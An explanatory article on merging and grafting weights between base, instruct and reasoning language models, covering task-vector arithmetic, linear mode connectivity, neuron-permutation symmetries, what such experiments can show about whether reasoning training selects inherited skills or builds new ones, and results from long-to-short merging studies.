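# Mixing and Transplanting Weights Between Base, Instruct and Reasoning Models

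## The models, the subtraction and the question

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained neural networks by simple arithmetic, with no further training. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a small modern language model has about eight billion of them. Two networks of the same shape have matching lists of weights, so a researcher can subtract one list from the other, average the two, or copy part of one into the other, and then run the result as a model.

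A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. These models are well suited to mixing and transplanting weights because developers usually make them by training an existing language model further. If the architecture stays the same, the old and new models differ only in the values of their weights, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a complete record of what the training changed. Nobody can read that record directly, but one can add half of it to the old model, or add it to a different model, and see how the result behaves.

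### From base model to thinking model

Every model discussed here starts with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and may or may not answer a question. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models often give unformatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contains no worked examples, but occasionally solve hard problems if enough replies are sampled.

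The training that follows is called post-training. *WildTrace* (2026) lists its three usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses token by token. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training item is a question with a preferred and a less-preferred response, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training reinforces them according to a reward. For mathematics and code, the reward can be as simple as the one Yue and colleagues define, where r = 1 if a checking program finds the final answer correct and r = 0 if not. Training then seeks weights that maximize the average r over many problems. A popular algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score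 above the group's average.

An instruct model is a base model with enough post-training to follow instructions and reply without a long written chain of thought. A thinking model has been trained to write such a chain first. The two main training methods are distillation, which here means supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from a stronger thinking model, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhu and Li report that distilled models consistently comply when told to think briefly, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning often keep reasoning even when told to skip straight to the answer.

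*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (Horoi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that transfers reasoning from Nemotron-Nano to Tülu 3. The experiment involves four related models with about eight billion weights each. Meta trained its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Nvidia then trained that instruct model into Nemotron-Nano, a thinking model. The Allen Institute for AI independently post-trained the same base model into Tülu 3, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as described in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). Nemotron-Nano and Tülu 3 therefore share a base model but were trained from it separately.

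*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes training details that the label "reasoning model" leaves out. Nvidia trained Nemotron-Nano in three supervised stages, followed by two short rounds of preference optimization. The first stage used only reasoning traces in mathematics, code and science, with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, as the teacher. The second mixed in ordinary short answers, so that a line in the prompt could switch the long reasoning on or off. The third covered chat, instruction following and tool use. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 10.0% and the finished Nemotron-Nano 61.3%. The checkpoint saved before the preference rounds had already reached 62.5%, so imitation produced the whole gain in mathematics. The preference rounds mainly improved instruction following, which rose from 69.9% to 79.3% on the IFEval benchmark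 in reasoning mode. Nvidia used reinforcement learning for reasoning only on its largest model, Ultra, partly because it had worked less well than distillation in preliminary runs on smaller models.

Other thinking models were trained with different mixes of methods. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine thinking models, four trained by distillation, four by reinforcement learning alone, and one by both. The first three rows of the table follow that paper's classification, and the last two follow *Llama-Nemotron*.

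| Thinking model | Starting point | Training from there |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Distillation |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | Reinforcement learning only |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | Supervised training on reasoning demonstrations, then reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron-Nano (8B) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Distillation and other supervised training, then preference optimization |
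| Nemotron-Ultra (253B) | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, after changes to the architecture | Recovery training, distillation, reinforcement learning for reasoning, short runs for instructions and chat |

Models with only one kind of post-training, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero, are useful to researchers, but most models built for general use combine several. The model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in many task environments at once, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback.

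### The arithmetic

Suppose a model had only two weights. Let the instruct model be (0.50, −0.20) and the thinking model derived from it be (0.58, −0.24). Subtracting each instruct weight from the corresponding thinking weight gives (0.08, −0.04). This is the weight difference, also called a task vector.

Interpolation mixes two models in a chosen proportion:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

Here θ stands for a full list of weights, A is the instruct model, B is the thinking model, and the mixing ratio λ sets the thinking model's share. With λ = 0.25, the first weight becomes 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.52 and the second becomes −0.21. Starting from the instruct model and adding a quarter of the weight difference gives the same two numbers. The formula returns the instruct model at λ = 0 and the thinking model at λ = 1, but λ can also lie outside that range. With λ = −1 the result is (0.42, −0.16),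 which is as far from the instruct model as the thinking model is, but in the direction opposite to the one training took.

Grafting takes the difference between two models and adds it to a third:

θ_new = θ_host + α(θ_donor − θ_reference)

The factor α sets the strength of the graft. Suppose the host is a sibling of the instruct model with weights (0.47, −0.15), the donor is the thinking model and the reference is the instruct model. Then α = 1 gives (0.55, −0.19), and α = 0.5 gives (0.51, −0.17). If the host and reference are the same model, grafting is interpolation with α in place of λ. If they differ, the new model generally does not lie on a straight line between any two of the originals, and its behaviour is harder to predict.

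Both operations require matching models. *Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) lists three conditions for a graft: identical layer structure and dimensions, the same vocabulary with the same numbering, and ideally a common pre-trained ancestor. The first condition excludes some obvious candidates, such as Nvidia's two larger Nemotron models. Nvidia derived them from Llama models by removing the attention mechanism from some blocks and narrowing the feed-forward layers in others, so their weights can't be subtracted element by element from those of the original Llama models.

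The common ancestor matters because unrelated networks may order their neurons differently. Horoi and colleagues explain that the neurons in a feed-forward layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as the neighbouring matrices are reordered to match. Neuron 412 in one network may therefore have the same function as neuron 37 in another, and subtracting the networks' weights position by position then gives a meaningless result. Models that descend from one checkpoint start with the same ordering and may largely keep it. Shared descent is also the usual reason to expect linear mode connectivity, which means that loss stays low all along the straight line between two sets of weights.

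The method is older than thinking models. In March 2022, *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues) fine-tuned an image classifier 72 times from one starting point with different training settings, then averaged weights instead of keeping only the best run. Adding a model to the average only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall produced a score of 81.03% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 80.38% for the best single model. In December 2022, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues) trained the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs dropped from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency, while a random change of the same size left it at 4.8%. The paper also used analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", in which the differences from three tasks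 improve a model on the fourth. Grafting a reasoning difference follows the same pattern, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as A, Nemotron-Nano as B, Tülu 3 as C, and a model that nobody has trained as D.

### Three subtractions under one name

What "the reasoning difference" contains depends on which model one subtracts.

The most direct choice of model to subtract is the thinking model's own parent. Horoi and colleagues subtract Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Nemotron-Nano, which leaves exactly the changes from Nvidia's training. That training included the on/off switch, chat data, tool use and preference rounds, so even this difference is broader than reasoning. When the parent is a base model, as with Open-Reasoner-Zero, the difference must also contain whatever taught the model to give an orderly answer.

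Subtracting a sibling instruct model looks much the same on paper and means something else. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B makes the trap plain. Venhoff and colleagues pair it with the base model Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the parent of Nemotron-Nano, is only its sibling. Write θ₀ for the common base model, and the subtraction comes apart into two pieces:

θ_thinking − θ_instruct = (θ_thinking − θ₀) − (θ_instruct − θ₀)

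Subtracting an instruct model from a thinking model trained separately from the same base gives the change from reasoning training plus the change from instruction training with its sign reversed. For example, if the base model's weights are (0.45, −0.10), the instruct model's are (0.50, −0.20) and the thinking model's are (0.51, −0.11), then thinking minus instruct is (0.01, 0.09). The second weight dominates this difference, although reasoning training moved it only from −0.10 to −0.11. The 0.09 is 0.10 from undoing the instruction training, less the 0.01 by which reasoning training lowered the weight. Anyone who measures the size of such a difference, or adds it to another model, is therefore measuring or adding both changes.

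Interpolating between separately trained branches is less troublesome, because one can simply look for a mixture that works. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes something close to this. Nvidia faced a trade-off between reasoning and chat, so it blended two checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning, one strong in reasoning and the other in chat. This is good engineering, but the blend alone does not show which training produced which changes in the weights.

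Zbeeb and colleagues try to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They take a Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO and subtract one fine-tuned with supervision on the same data, the grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. They hope that what both models learned from the data cancels, leaving only the contribution of reinforcement learning. Whether it does depends on where GRPO training started, which the paper describes inconsistently. The abstract describes two identically initialized models, one fine-tuned with supervision and the other with GRPO, but the description of the experiments says the GRPO model was "further trained" on the same data. If GRPO started from the supervised checkpoint, the difference contains only the effect of reinforcement learning. If both models started from the same earlier checkpoint, the difference also includes the changes from supervised training, with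 their sign reversed. The shared knowledge would then cancel only if both methods stored it in the same weights, which is a hypothesis.

The Tülu 3 release allows a cleaner subtraction because Lambert and colleagues published a checkpoint after every training stage. Subtracting the DPO checkpoint from the final model isolates the effect of the reinforcement-learning stage on the weights. However, that stage trained an instruct model on mathematics and precise instruction following, so the difference is not the one that makes a thinking model. "Non-reasoning" is still a loose label for Tülu 3, since this last stage raised the MATH benchmark score of the largest version, with 405 billion weights, from 59.9% to 67.3%.

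### The two accounts

The arithmetic bears on a dispute about how deeply reasoning training changes a model. Post-training may alter the base model only superficially, or long reinforcement learning may change it more deeply.

The selection account holds that reasoning training mainly changes when and how reliably a model uses abilities its base model already had, such as checking a step, abandoning a bad approach or setting a subgoal.

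The new-structure account holds that reasoning training builds computations into the thinking model's weights that have no counterpart in the base model, whether the model learns by imitating a teacher or by trial and error with a reward.

Few researchers apply either account to all kinds of training. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already produce, while distillation can bring in reasoning patterns from outside. They leave open whether more training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might go further. Venhoff and colleagues draw the same distinction from different evidence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) states the opposing claim about reinforcement learning in its title.

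Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* gives some support both to the view that training adds new abilities and to the view that it draws out existing ones. It calls large-scale reinforcement learning essential for a student to surpass its teacher, because it lets the model explore new possibilities. But when a round of training on human preferences also raised scores in mathematics and science, which neither its data nor its reward had targeted, the paper's explanation was that the model had learned to use its existing knowledge better. The first claim is weaker evidence for new structure than it sounds. The Ultra model did overtake its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, on a test of graduate-level science after reinforcement learning, but Ultra's own base model may already have had that ability.

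If distillation and reinforcement learning do different things, the donor model's training limits what a weight experiment can show. Nemotron-Nano learned its long-form mathematics from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so moving its weight difference into Tülu 3 tests the effect of distillation on the weights and provides very little evidence about reinforcement learning. Because Nemotron-Nano's parent is an instruct model, an ability the parent already had may come from pre-training or from Meta's post-training, and subtracting the parent's weights cannot distinguish the two sources.

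## What mixing or transplanting weights can and cannot show

The conclusions a weight experiment can support depend as much on its design as on the donor's training. Mixing two models can fail even when both have the same ability, because they may store it in different weights. A graft can succeed whether the host already had the ability or got it from the graft. Research on image and text classifiers helps to distinguish these cases and identifies experiments that cannot distinguish them.

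### The straight line between two models

Linear mode connectivity is a claim about every mixture of two models A and B:

L(θ(λ)) ≤ max(L(θ_A), L(θ_B)) + ε, for all λ from 0 to 1

L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and ε is a small tolerance. If the loss rises well above its values at both endpoints somewhere along the line, researchers call this a loss barrier.

The original evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of a randomly initialized network, trained them on the same images in different random orders, and tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two. Each copy worked well by itself, but for every network except the smallest, error among the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing. They then tried training a network before copying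 it. ResNet-20, a small classifier, needed 3% of its training before its copies could be mixed without a barrier, meaning that error rose by less than 2%. The larger ResNet-50 needed 20%. Copies made after this shared training had less time to train apart, but on the two networks where the researchers instead gave them a full-length training run, the result was the same, so the shared early training explained the improvement.

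Frankle and colleagues measure the barrier from the average error of the two endpoints, not from the error of the worse one. The choice hardly matters when the two networks are equally good, and *BUMP* (2026) restricts its definition to models with about the same loss. But instruct and thinking models differ greatly on hard mathematics. Suppose the instruct model solves 10% of the problems, the thinking model solves 60%, and every mixture short of the pure thinking model solves 10%. With error rate as the loss, these mixtures satisfy the inequality above, because none does worse than the instruct model. The inequality therefore excludes collapse but does not imply that reasoning appears gradually as λ rises. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, use a stricter baseline, the average of the two losses weighted by λ. By that measure,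 the same mixtures have a barrier of almost 50 percentage points.

### A shared ancestor is no guarantee

Several papers on merging treat descent from the same base model as enough for the inequality to hold. Zbeeb and colleagues first write that models fine-tuned from the same initialization "typically" share a low-loss region, then drop "typically" and state the inequality for any two such models. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) offer a proof in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*. Their method chooses a mixing ratio for each question, so it needs every mixture to work. Their proposition on "interpolation validity" is that every mixture of an instruct model and a thinking model satisfies the inequality if both descend from one base model.

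Models fine-tuned from one pre-trained model stay in the same basin, or low-loss region, as that model. If the basin is roughly convex, the straight line between any two of these models also stays inside it. The instruct and thinking models both come from one base model, so under this assumption there is no high-loss barrier on the line between them.

The claim about basins is an experimental finding, although Yang and colleagues present it as a theorem. They credit it to *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020). Neyshabur and colleagues took an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. Two runs from the pre-trained weights generally had no barrier between them, while two runs from the same random weights did. They left out language, noting that transfer learning on text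 differs in character from that on images.

The proof depends mostly on the assumption that the basin is convex. A crescent is connected, but the straight line between its tips runs outside it, so it is not convex. Assuming convexity therefore comes very close to assuming that there is no barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a convex set, so the premise of the supposed theorem already contains its conclusion.

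Yang and colleagues also report a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models' weights in every layer, which they take as a sign of linear mode connectivity. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of weights, and a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. At 0.99, two vectors of equal length still differ by a vector 14% as long as either of them, and the calculation doesn't use the loss. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that tightens as the distance between two models shrinks, so closeness does help. But distance and barriers were only loosely related in the X-ray classifiers. The fine-tuned runs ended about 200 units apart with no barrier between them, while the runs from random weights ended only about 255 apart with a clear barrier.

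Juneja and colleagues found a counterexample. They compared many copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned from one checkpoint to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a small output layer. Yet some pairs had large barriers between them. The models fell into clusters, and mixing worked only within a cluster. Models in one cluster relied on shared words, a strategy that wrongly accepts "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat". Models in the other relied more on sentence structure.

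Even a model and its own descendant can have a barrier between them, as *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports for image classifiers fine-tuned with a large enough learning rate. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that the great width of modern language models makes them promising for merging, but adds that this "does not guarantee" safe merging of arbitrary fine-tuned checkpoints. Common descent makes a barrier less likely, but only testing the mixtures can rule one out. Yang and colleagues tested fixed mixtures at λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and all three had higher average accuracy than the instruct model. Those measurements are better support for their method than the proposition is.

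A line without barriers between a thinking model and its parent favours the selection account only weakly, because the two may still solve problems in different ways. Barriers between BERT models did match differences in strategy, and *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* makes the general claim that linearly connected classifiers behave identically on images altered to reveal which features they rely on. But the classifiers in each study did the same task, whereas developers train a thinking model to behave differently from its parent. A new ability could also sit in weights that the parent hardly used, in which case adding it would create no barrier because it would not disturb what the parent already does.

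### Same function, different weights

Reordered neurons can put a barrier even between networks that compute exactly the same thing. Take a network with two hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, u₁x) + v₂ · max(0, u₂x)

In network A, u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = −1. Neuron 1 handles positive inputs, neuron 2 handles negative ones, and the network returns its input unchanged. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, so u₁ = v₁ = −1 and u₂ = v₂ = 1, and it also returns its input unchanged. Averaging A and B sets all four weights to 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. A mixture with ratio λ returns (1 − 2λ)²x for input x, so the output shrinks to 0 at λ = 1/2 and then grows back to x at λ = 1. Testing only the average could therefore wrongly suggest that the two networks have nothing in common.

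Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow more of these rearrangements. Horoi and colleagues also describe rotations and rescalings of the attention layers. For example, attention multiplies a "query" by a "key", so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the result unchanged. Because such changes alter a model's weights but not its function, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) applies them before testing the straight line between two models' weights. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) similarly counts two models as connected if some reordering of one removes the barrier.

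*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) concludes that researchers commonly see linear connectivity when models share early training or when their weights have been aligned. Base, instruct and thinking models from one family share early training. Transplanting weights into an unrelated model could work only if the weights are aligned first, which *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tries with independently trained language models. Without alignment, a failed mixture or graft between unrelated models is not evidence about whether they share an ability.

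### What a graft needs from its host

A first-order expansion, which treats the network as a straight-line function of its weights near the host, gives the approximate effect of a graft:

f(θ_host + δ) ≈ f(θ_host) + J(θ_host)δ

Here f(θ) is the model's outputs on some input, and δ is the weight difference. The Jacobian J(θ_host) gives how much each output changes per unit change in each weight, starting from the host's weights, so J(θ_host)δ is the predicted effect of the graft. Training produced δ by changing the reference model, where the corresponding effect is J(θ_reference)δ. The host shows the same effect only if the two products are about equal, which requires the weights that δ changes to affect both models' outputs in similar ways.

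Networks A and B show what happens otherwise. If δ raises v₁ by 0.5 and leaves the other weights unchanged, network A's outputs for positive inputs grow by half. In network B, v₁ goes from −1 to −0.5, so outputs for positive inputs stay the same and outputs for negative inputs shrink by half. The two networks behaved identically before the graft, so no test of their behaviour could have predicted this difference.

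Zbeeb and colleagues' explanation of why their graft works has the same gap. They argue that the difference between their two donor models points along a low-loss line, so adding it to a third model, the host, should be safe too. But the inequality covers only the line between the two donors, and the host is not on that line. The graft is plausible because the host's Jacobian is similar to the donors'. That similarity should fade as the host moves further from the reference, and any mismatch does more harm when δ is larger.

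The expansion is only a guide. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks and added all eight weight differences to the original model. In one version of CLIP, this raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Adding the same differences to a first-order approximation of the network raised it to only 57.1%, a little over a third of the gain. In the largest version, the approximation recovered about half of the gain. The rest depended on interactions among weights that the expansion leaves out.

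Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose another condition for success, called weight disentanglement, in which each weight difference changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. CLIP came close to this near its pre-trained weights, but less so when they scaled the differences up. Randomly initialized networks lacked it. Pre-training apparently prepares a network to take on separate changes without much interference. This inherited structure is not itself a reasoning ability, since a base model could be able to accommodate a new skill without already having it.

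### A toy model of the two accounts

As a hypothetical example, let a model's output be y = g × w, where w is a skill and g is a gain that sets how strongly the skill affects the output. The thinking model has g = 1 and w = 1, so y = 1.

On the selection account, the base model already has the skill (w = 1), but the skill doesn't affect the output because the gain g is 0. Training changes only g. A mixture of the two models has g = λ and w = 1, so its output is λ.

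On the new-structure account, the base model has g = 0 and w = 0, and training has to build both. A mixture has g = λ and w = λ, so its output, gw, is λ². Halfway between the models, at λ = 0.5, the output is 0.5 on the selection account and 0.25 on the new-structure account. At λ = 0.25, the outputs are 0.25 and about 0.06, respectively.

The shape of this curve can't show whether a real model's skill is new or inherited, because the exponent is just the number of changed weights that are multiplied together. A wholly new skill would grow as λ if the base model already had g = 1 for some other purpose and training added only w. An inherited skill would grow as λ² if selecting it needed two changes, one to recognize a hard problem and one to raise the gain. Signals in a real network pass through dozens of layers, so many changed weights can multiply one another. With five of them, the output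 at λ = 0.5 is only about 3% of its full value.

The toy model is more useful for grafts. Adding the whole difference to a copy of the base model gives y = 1 under both accounts. Adding only the change in g gives y = 1 if the base model already had the skill, as the selection account holds, and y = 0 if it did not, as the new-structure account holds. The results reverse when the whole difference is added to a host that lacks the skill. The selection account then gives y = 0, because there is no skill to turn up, and the new-structure account gives y = 1, because the difference includes the skill.

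### How a smooth change can look abrupt

A model's behaviour can jump even when everything inside it changes evenly. To choose the next token, a language model gives each candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The gap between two candidates' scores is their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose that, as an illustration, the log-odds of starting to reason rather than answering at once are 100(λ − 0.5). The log-odds then rise in a straight line, and the probability of reasoning is

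p = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(λ − 0.5)))

As λ rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the log-odds rise from −2 to +2, and the model goes from reasoning 12% of the time to 88%. A researcher who tested mixtures in steps of 0.1 would see the model almost never reason at 0.4 and almost always reason at 0.6, and might think that a mechanism had suddenly appeared. If the log-odds rose with a slope of 10 instead of 100, the model would reason 45% of the time at 0.48 and 55% at 0.52.

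Long solutions can also produce a jump when a benchmark checks only the final answer, because a modest improvement in each step then looks like a new ability. If an answer needs 50 correct steps in a row and each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole answer is correct about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it is correct about 61% of the time.

Yang and colleagues give a theorem that accuracy rises steadily with λ, but jumps like these violate its condition. The theorem requires the slope of accuracy's deviation from the straight line between the two endpoints to stay below the total gap in accuracy, which cannot exceed 1. If success depended entirely on starting to reason, the curve above would have a slope of 25 at its midpoint, too steep for the theorem to apply, even though the curve never falls. They also bound how far an internal representation can move per unit of λ, but the bound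 multiplies together a factor for every later layer. If each of 36 layers could double a difference, the product would be about 69 billion, which is large enough to permit practically any jump.

Their data contain a fairly sharp change. In one pair of models, no reply opened an explicit reasoning block at λ = 0.3, and nearly all did at λ = 0.7. Such a result favors neither account, because the same switch could turn on an inherited skill or a new one. Recording the log-odds at each λ, instead of only counting replies, would at least show whether the model's internal scores jumped too.

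### What each account predicts

The table applies these arguments to the main experimental designs. It assumes that the mixture or graft leaves the model's ordinary language ability intact.

| Experiment | Selection account | New-structure account | What a success decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate mixes | Reasoning increases with λ, perhaps abruptly | The same, possibly with a slower start | **Nothing; the predictions coincide.** The shape of the curve is weak evidence |
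| Full graft onto a sibling | Works, because the sibling inherited the ability and the graft activates it | Works, because the graft carries the ability and the sibling's weights are compatible | **Nothing; the predictions coincide** |
| Partial graft of only the weights that trigger or steer reasoning | Works | Produces longer answers with little gain in accuracy | Favours selection, if the grafted part does not contain the skill |
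| Graft onto an unrelated host, weights not aligned | Fails | Fails | Neither account expects a success, and **a failure decides nothing** |
| Graft onto an unrelated host that lacks the ability, weights aligned | Changes the style of answers at most | Can work | Favours new structure |

A partial graft is the most promising design, but even a small graft could transfer the skill itself rather than trigger one the host already has, because new structure could be compact and sit in a few layers. One test, based on the toy model, is to add the same part to a compatible host that lacks the skill. If accuracy still rises, the part does more than amplify an existing skill. The host's history also matters, because a skill already present in Tülu 3 may come from its own reinforcement learning rather than from the base model.

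A partial graft can fail because it separates weights that work only together, and a mixture can fail because of a loss barrier between the models, so neither failure alone shows that training added new structure. Testing the resulting model on ordinary text prediction and simple questions helps detect these problems. If its performance on those collapses too, the operation has damaged the model, and a low mathematics score is little evidence of what the base model could do.

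Grafts between unrelated models are harder to interpret because aligning the weights is imperfect. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) describes transferring the weight changes from fine-tuning one image classifier to another with a different initialization, after reordering neurons to match. In one test, the source was pre-trained on 10% of ImageNet and the host on all of it, and the resulting model inherited the host's better performance on new images. So even between unrelated models, part of the ability seen after a graft can come from the host. To test the new-structure account fairly, researchers need to establish beforehand that the host lacks the skill, with more evidence than a single low benchmark score.

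## Mixing an instruct model and a thinking model in varying proportions

Long-to-short merging began as a way to save tokens. Thinking models often write thousands of tokens on problems that need only a few lines, and averaging their weights with a terser model's shortens the replies without further training. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report, describes the simplest version, an equal average (λ = 0.5) of a long-reasoning model and a short-answering one. Merging increased accuracy per token, but extra reinforcement learning with a penalty on long replies increased it more.

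*Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging* (Wu, Yao et al., 2025) compared several ways of mixing Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The 7-billion-weight pair was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answers briefly, and the thinking model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They averaged 32.8% and 54.5% respectively across six mathematics benchmarks. Averaging their weights equally produced a model that scored 48.6%, with replies 35% shorter than the thinking model's. TIES-Merging, which discards small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts before adding up the rest, reached 54.8% with replies 53% shorter.

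The test conditions may have favored the mixes. The team capped thinking-model replies at about 10,000 tokens, and the thinking parent averaged 8,675 tokens on the 2024 AIME, so many of its replies were probably cut off before reaching an answer. A mix that finishes sooner has an advantage under that cap even if it reasons no better.

Han Wu and colleagues also found phrases such as "wait" or "double-check" in 99.1% of the thinking parent's replies, 84.4% of the equal average's and 30.5% of the TIES mix's. The TIES mix was still more accurate than the equal average, so visible self-checking is a poor measure of how much reasoning ability a mix has kept.

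### Averages that failed

At 1.5 billion weights, the equal average solved only 26.6% of the GSM8K problems, although each parent solved about 76%. Its replies averaged 3,429 tokens, longer than either parent's, and many contained self-checking phrases but ended in wrong answers. Task arithmetic solved 74.5% with the same two models, and it should differ from the equal average here only in its mixing ratio. If that is the only difference, the line between the two models' weights has a loss barrier near the middle, and a usable mix lies to one side of it.

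Two strong thinking models also mixed badly. Han Wu and colleagues averaged QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, both descended from Qwen2.5-32B. Each parent solves about 96% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and 90% of the harder MATH500, but the average solved 47.7% and 55.4%. Adding Qwen2.5-32B as a third equal share brought the scores back to 94.9% and 89.6%. The two-model average still solved 50.0% of the AIME competition problems, against 60.0% for either parent. Since it did better on these than on GSM8K, it probably kept its mathematical skill, and something probably disrupts its replies to easy questions. Both parents had the skill, so the failure can't be used to judge whether training had built it.

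The larger models had a milder problem, in that mixing did little to shorten their replies. The equal average's replies were 15% longer than the thinking parent's at 14 billion weights and 7% shorter at 32 billion. Averaging Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B kept only half of the weight difference between them, but the result nearly matched QwQ on GSM8K, scoring 96.0% against 96.1% and using 1,424 tokens per reply against 1,420.

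Later work on long-to-short merging mostly tries to choose better ratios. *Multi-objective Evolutionary Merging Enables Efficient Reasoning Models* calls methods with fixed settings "highly brittle" and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for good settings. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) gives each layer its own share of the thinking model. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (Xia, 2026) also sets the share layer by layer, and argues that merging methods wrongly assume that a model's outputs change in proportion to λ. The easiest way to check that assumption is to test many ratios between the same two models.

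### Far apart, but connected

Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, ran such a sweep on two pairs of Qwen3 models, each consisting of an Instruct and a Thinking model from the 2507 release. The models in one pair have 4 billion weights each. Those in the other have 30 billion each but use only a fraction of them for each token.

The researchers first measured how far apart the parents were, using the relative distance

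‖θ_thinking − θ_instruct‖ / ‖θ_instruct‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The result was 7.9% for the 4-billion pair and 3.8% for the 30-billion pair. Two pairs of models that others had merged successfully were only 0.55% and 0.64% apart. The differences were also dense, with changes spread over a vast number of weights instead of concentrated in a few.

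Lan and colleagues next tested pruning with DARE, a merging method that deletes a random fraction p of the weight changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average change the same. Earlier work had found fine-tuned models that kept their performance after losing 99% of their changes, but the Qwen3 models almost completely lost their language ability at 50%. Lan and colleagues conclude that no sparse subset of the changes can easily replace the full set, and that deep thinking is a coordinated adjustment across the network rather than a removable module.

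The test supports a weaker conclusion. At p = 0.5, DARE either deletes a change or doubles it, so every weight ends up wrong by the full size of its change. More generally, the size of the error is about

‖δ‖ √(p / (1 − p))

where δ is the weight difference. For the 4-billion model at p = 0.5, that is 7.9% of the model's own size. Pruning 99% of a difference of 0.6% would cause an error of only about 6%. The 4-billion model may therefore have failed because its difference was large, whatever its structure. The 30-billion model failed with an error of 3.8%, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a random deletion cannot tell whether a well-chosen subset would work. One of the team's own experiments suggests that it might. They copied only the most strongly changed weights from the thinking model into the instruct model, without rescaling, and the result worked about as well as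 ordinary mixes.

Although the two parents are far apart, no mixture on the line between them collapsed. The team tried seven established merging methods: plain weighted averaging; SLERP, which follows an arc instead of a straight line; TIES; DARE; and EMR, LORE and TWIN, which mask, compress or split the weight differences. The benchmarks were the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the harder HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and a creative-writing test. With plain averaging and SLERP, science scores stayed fairly stable at every ratio. Creative writing got worse at some ratios, mainly because of inconsistent formatting. Most of the methods gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and response length, so the choice of ratio mattered more than the choice of method.

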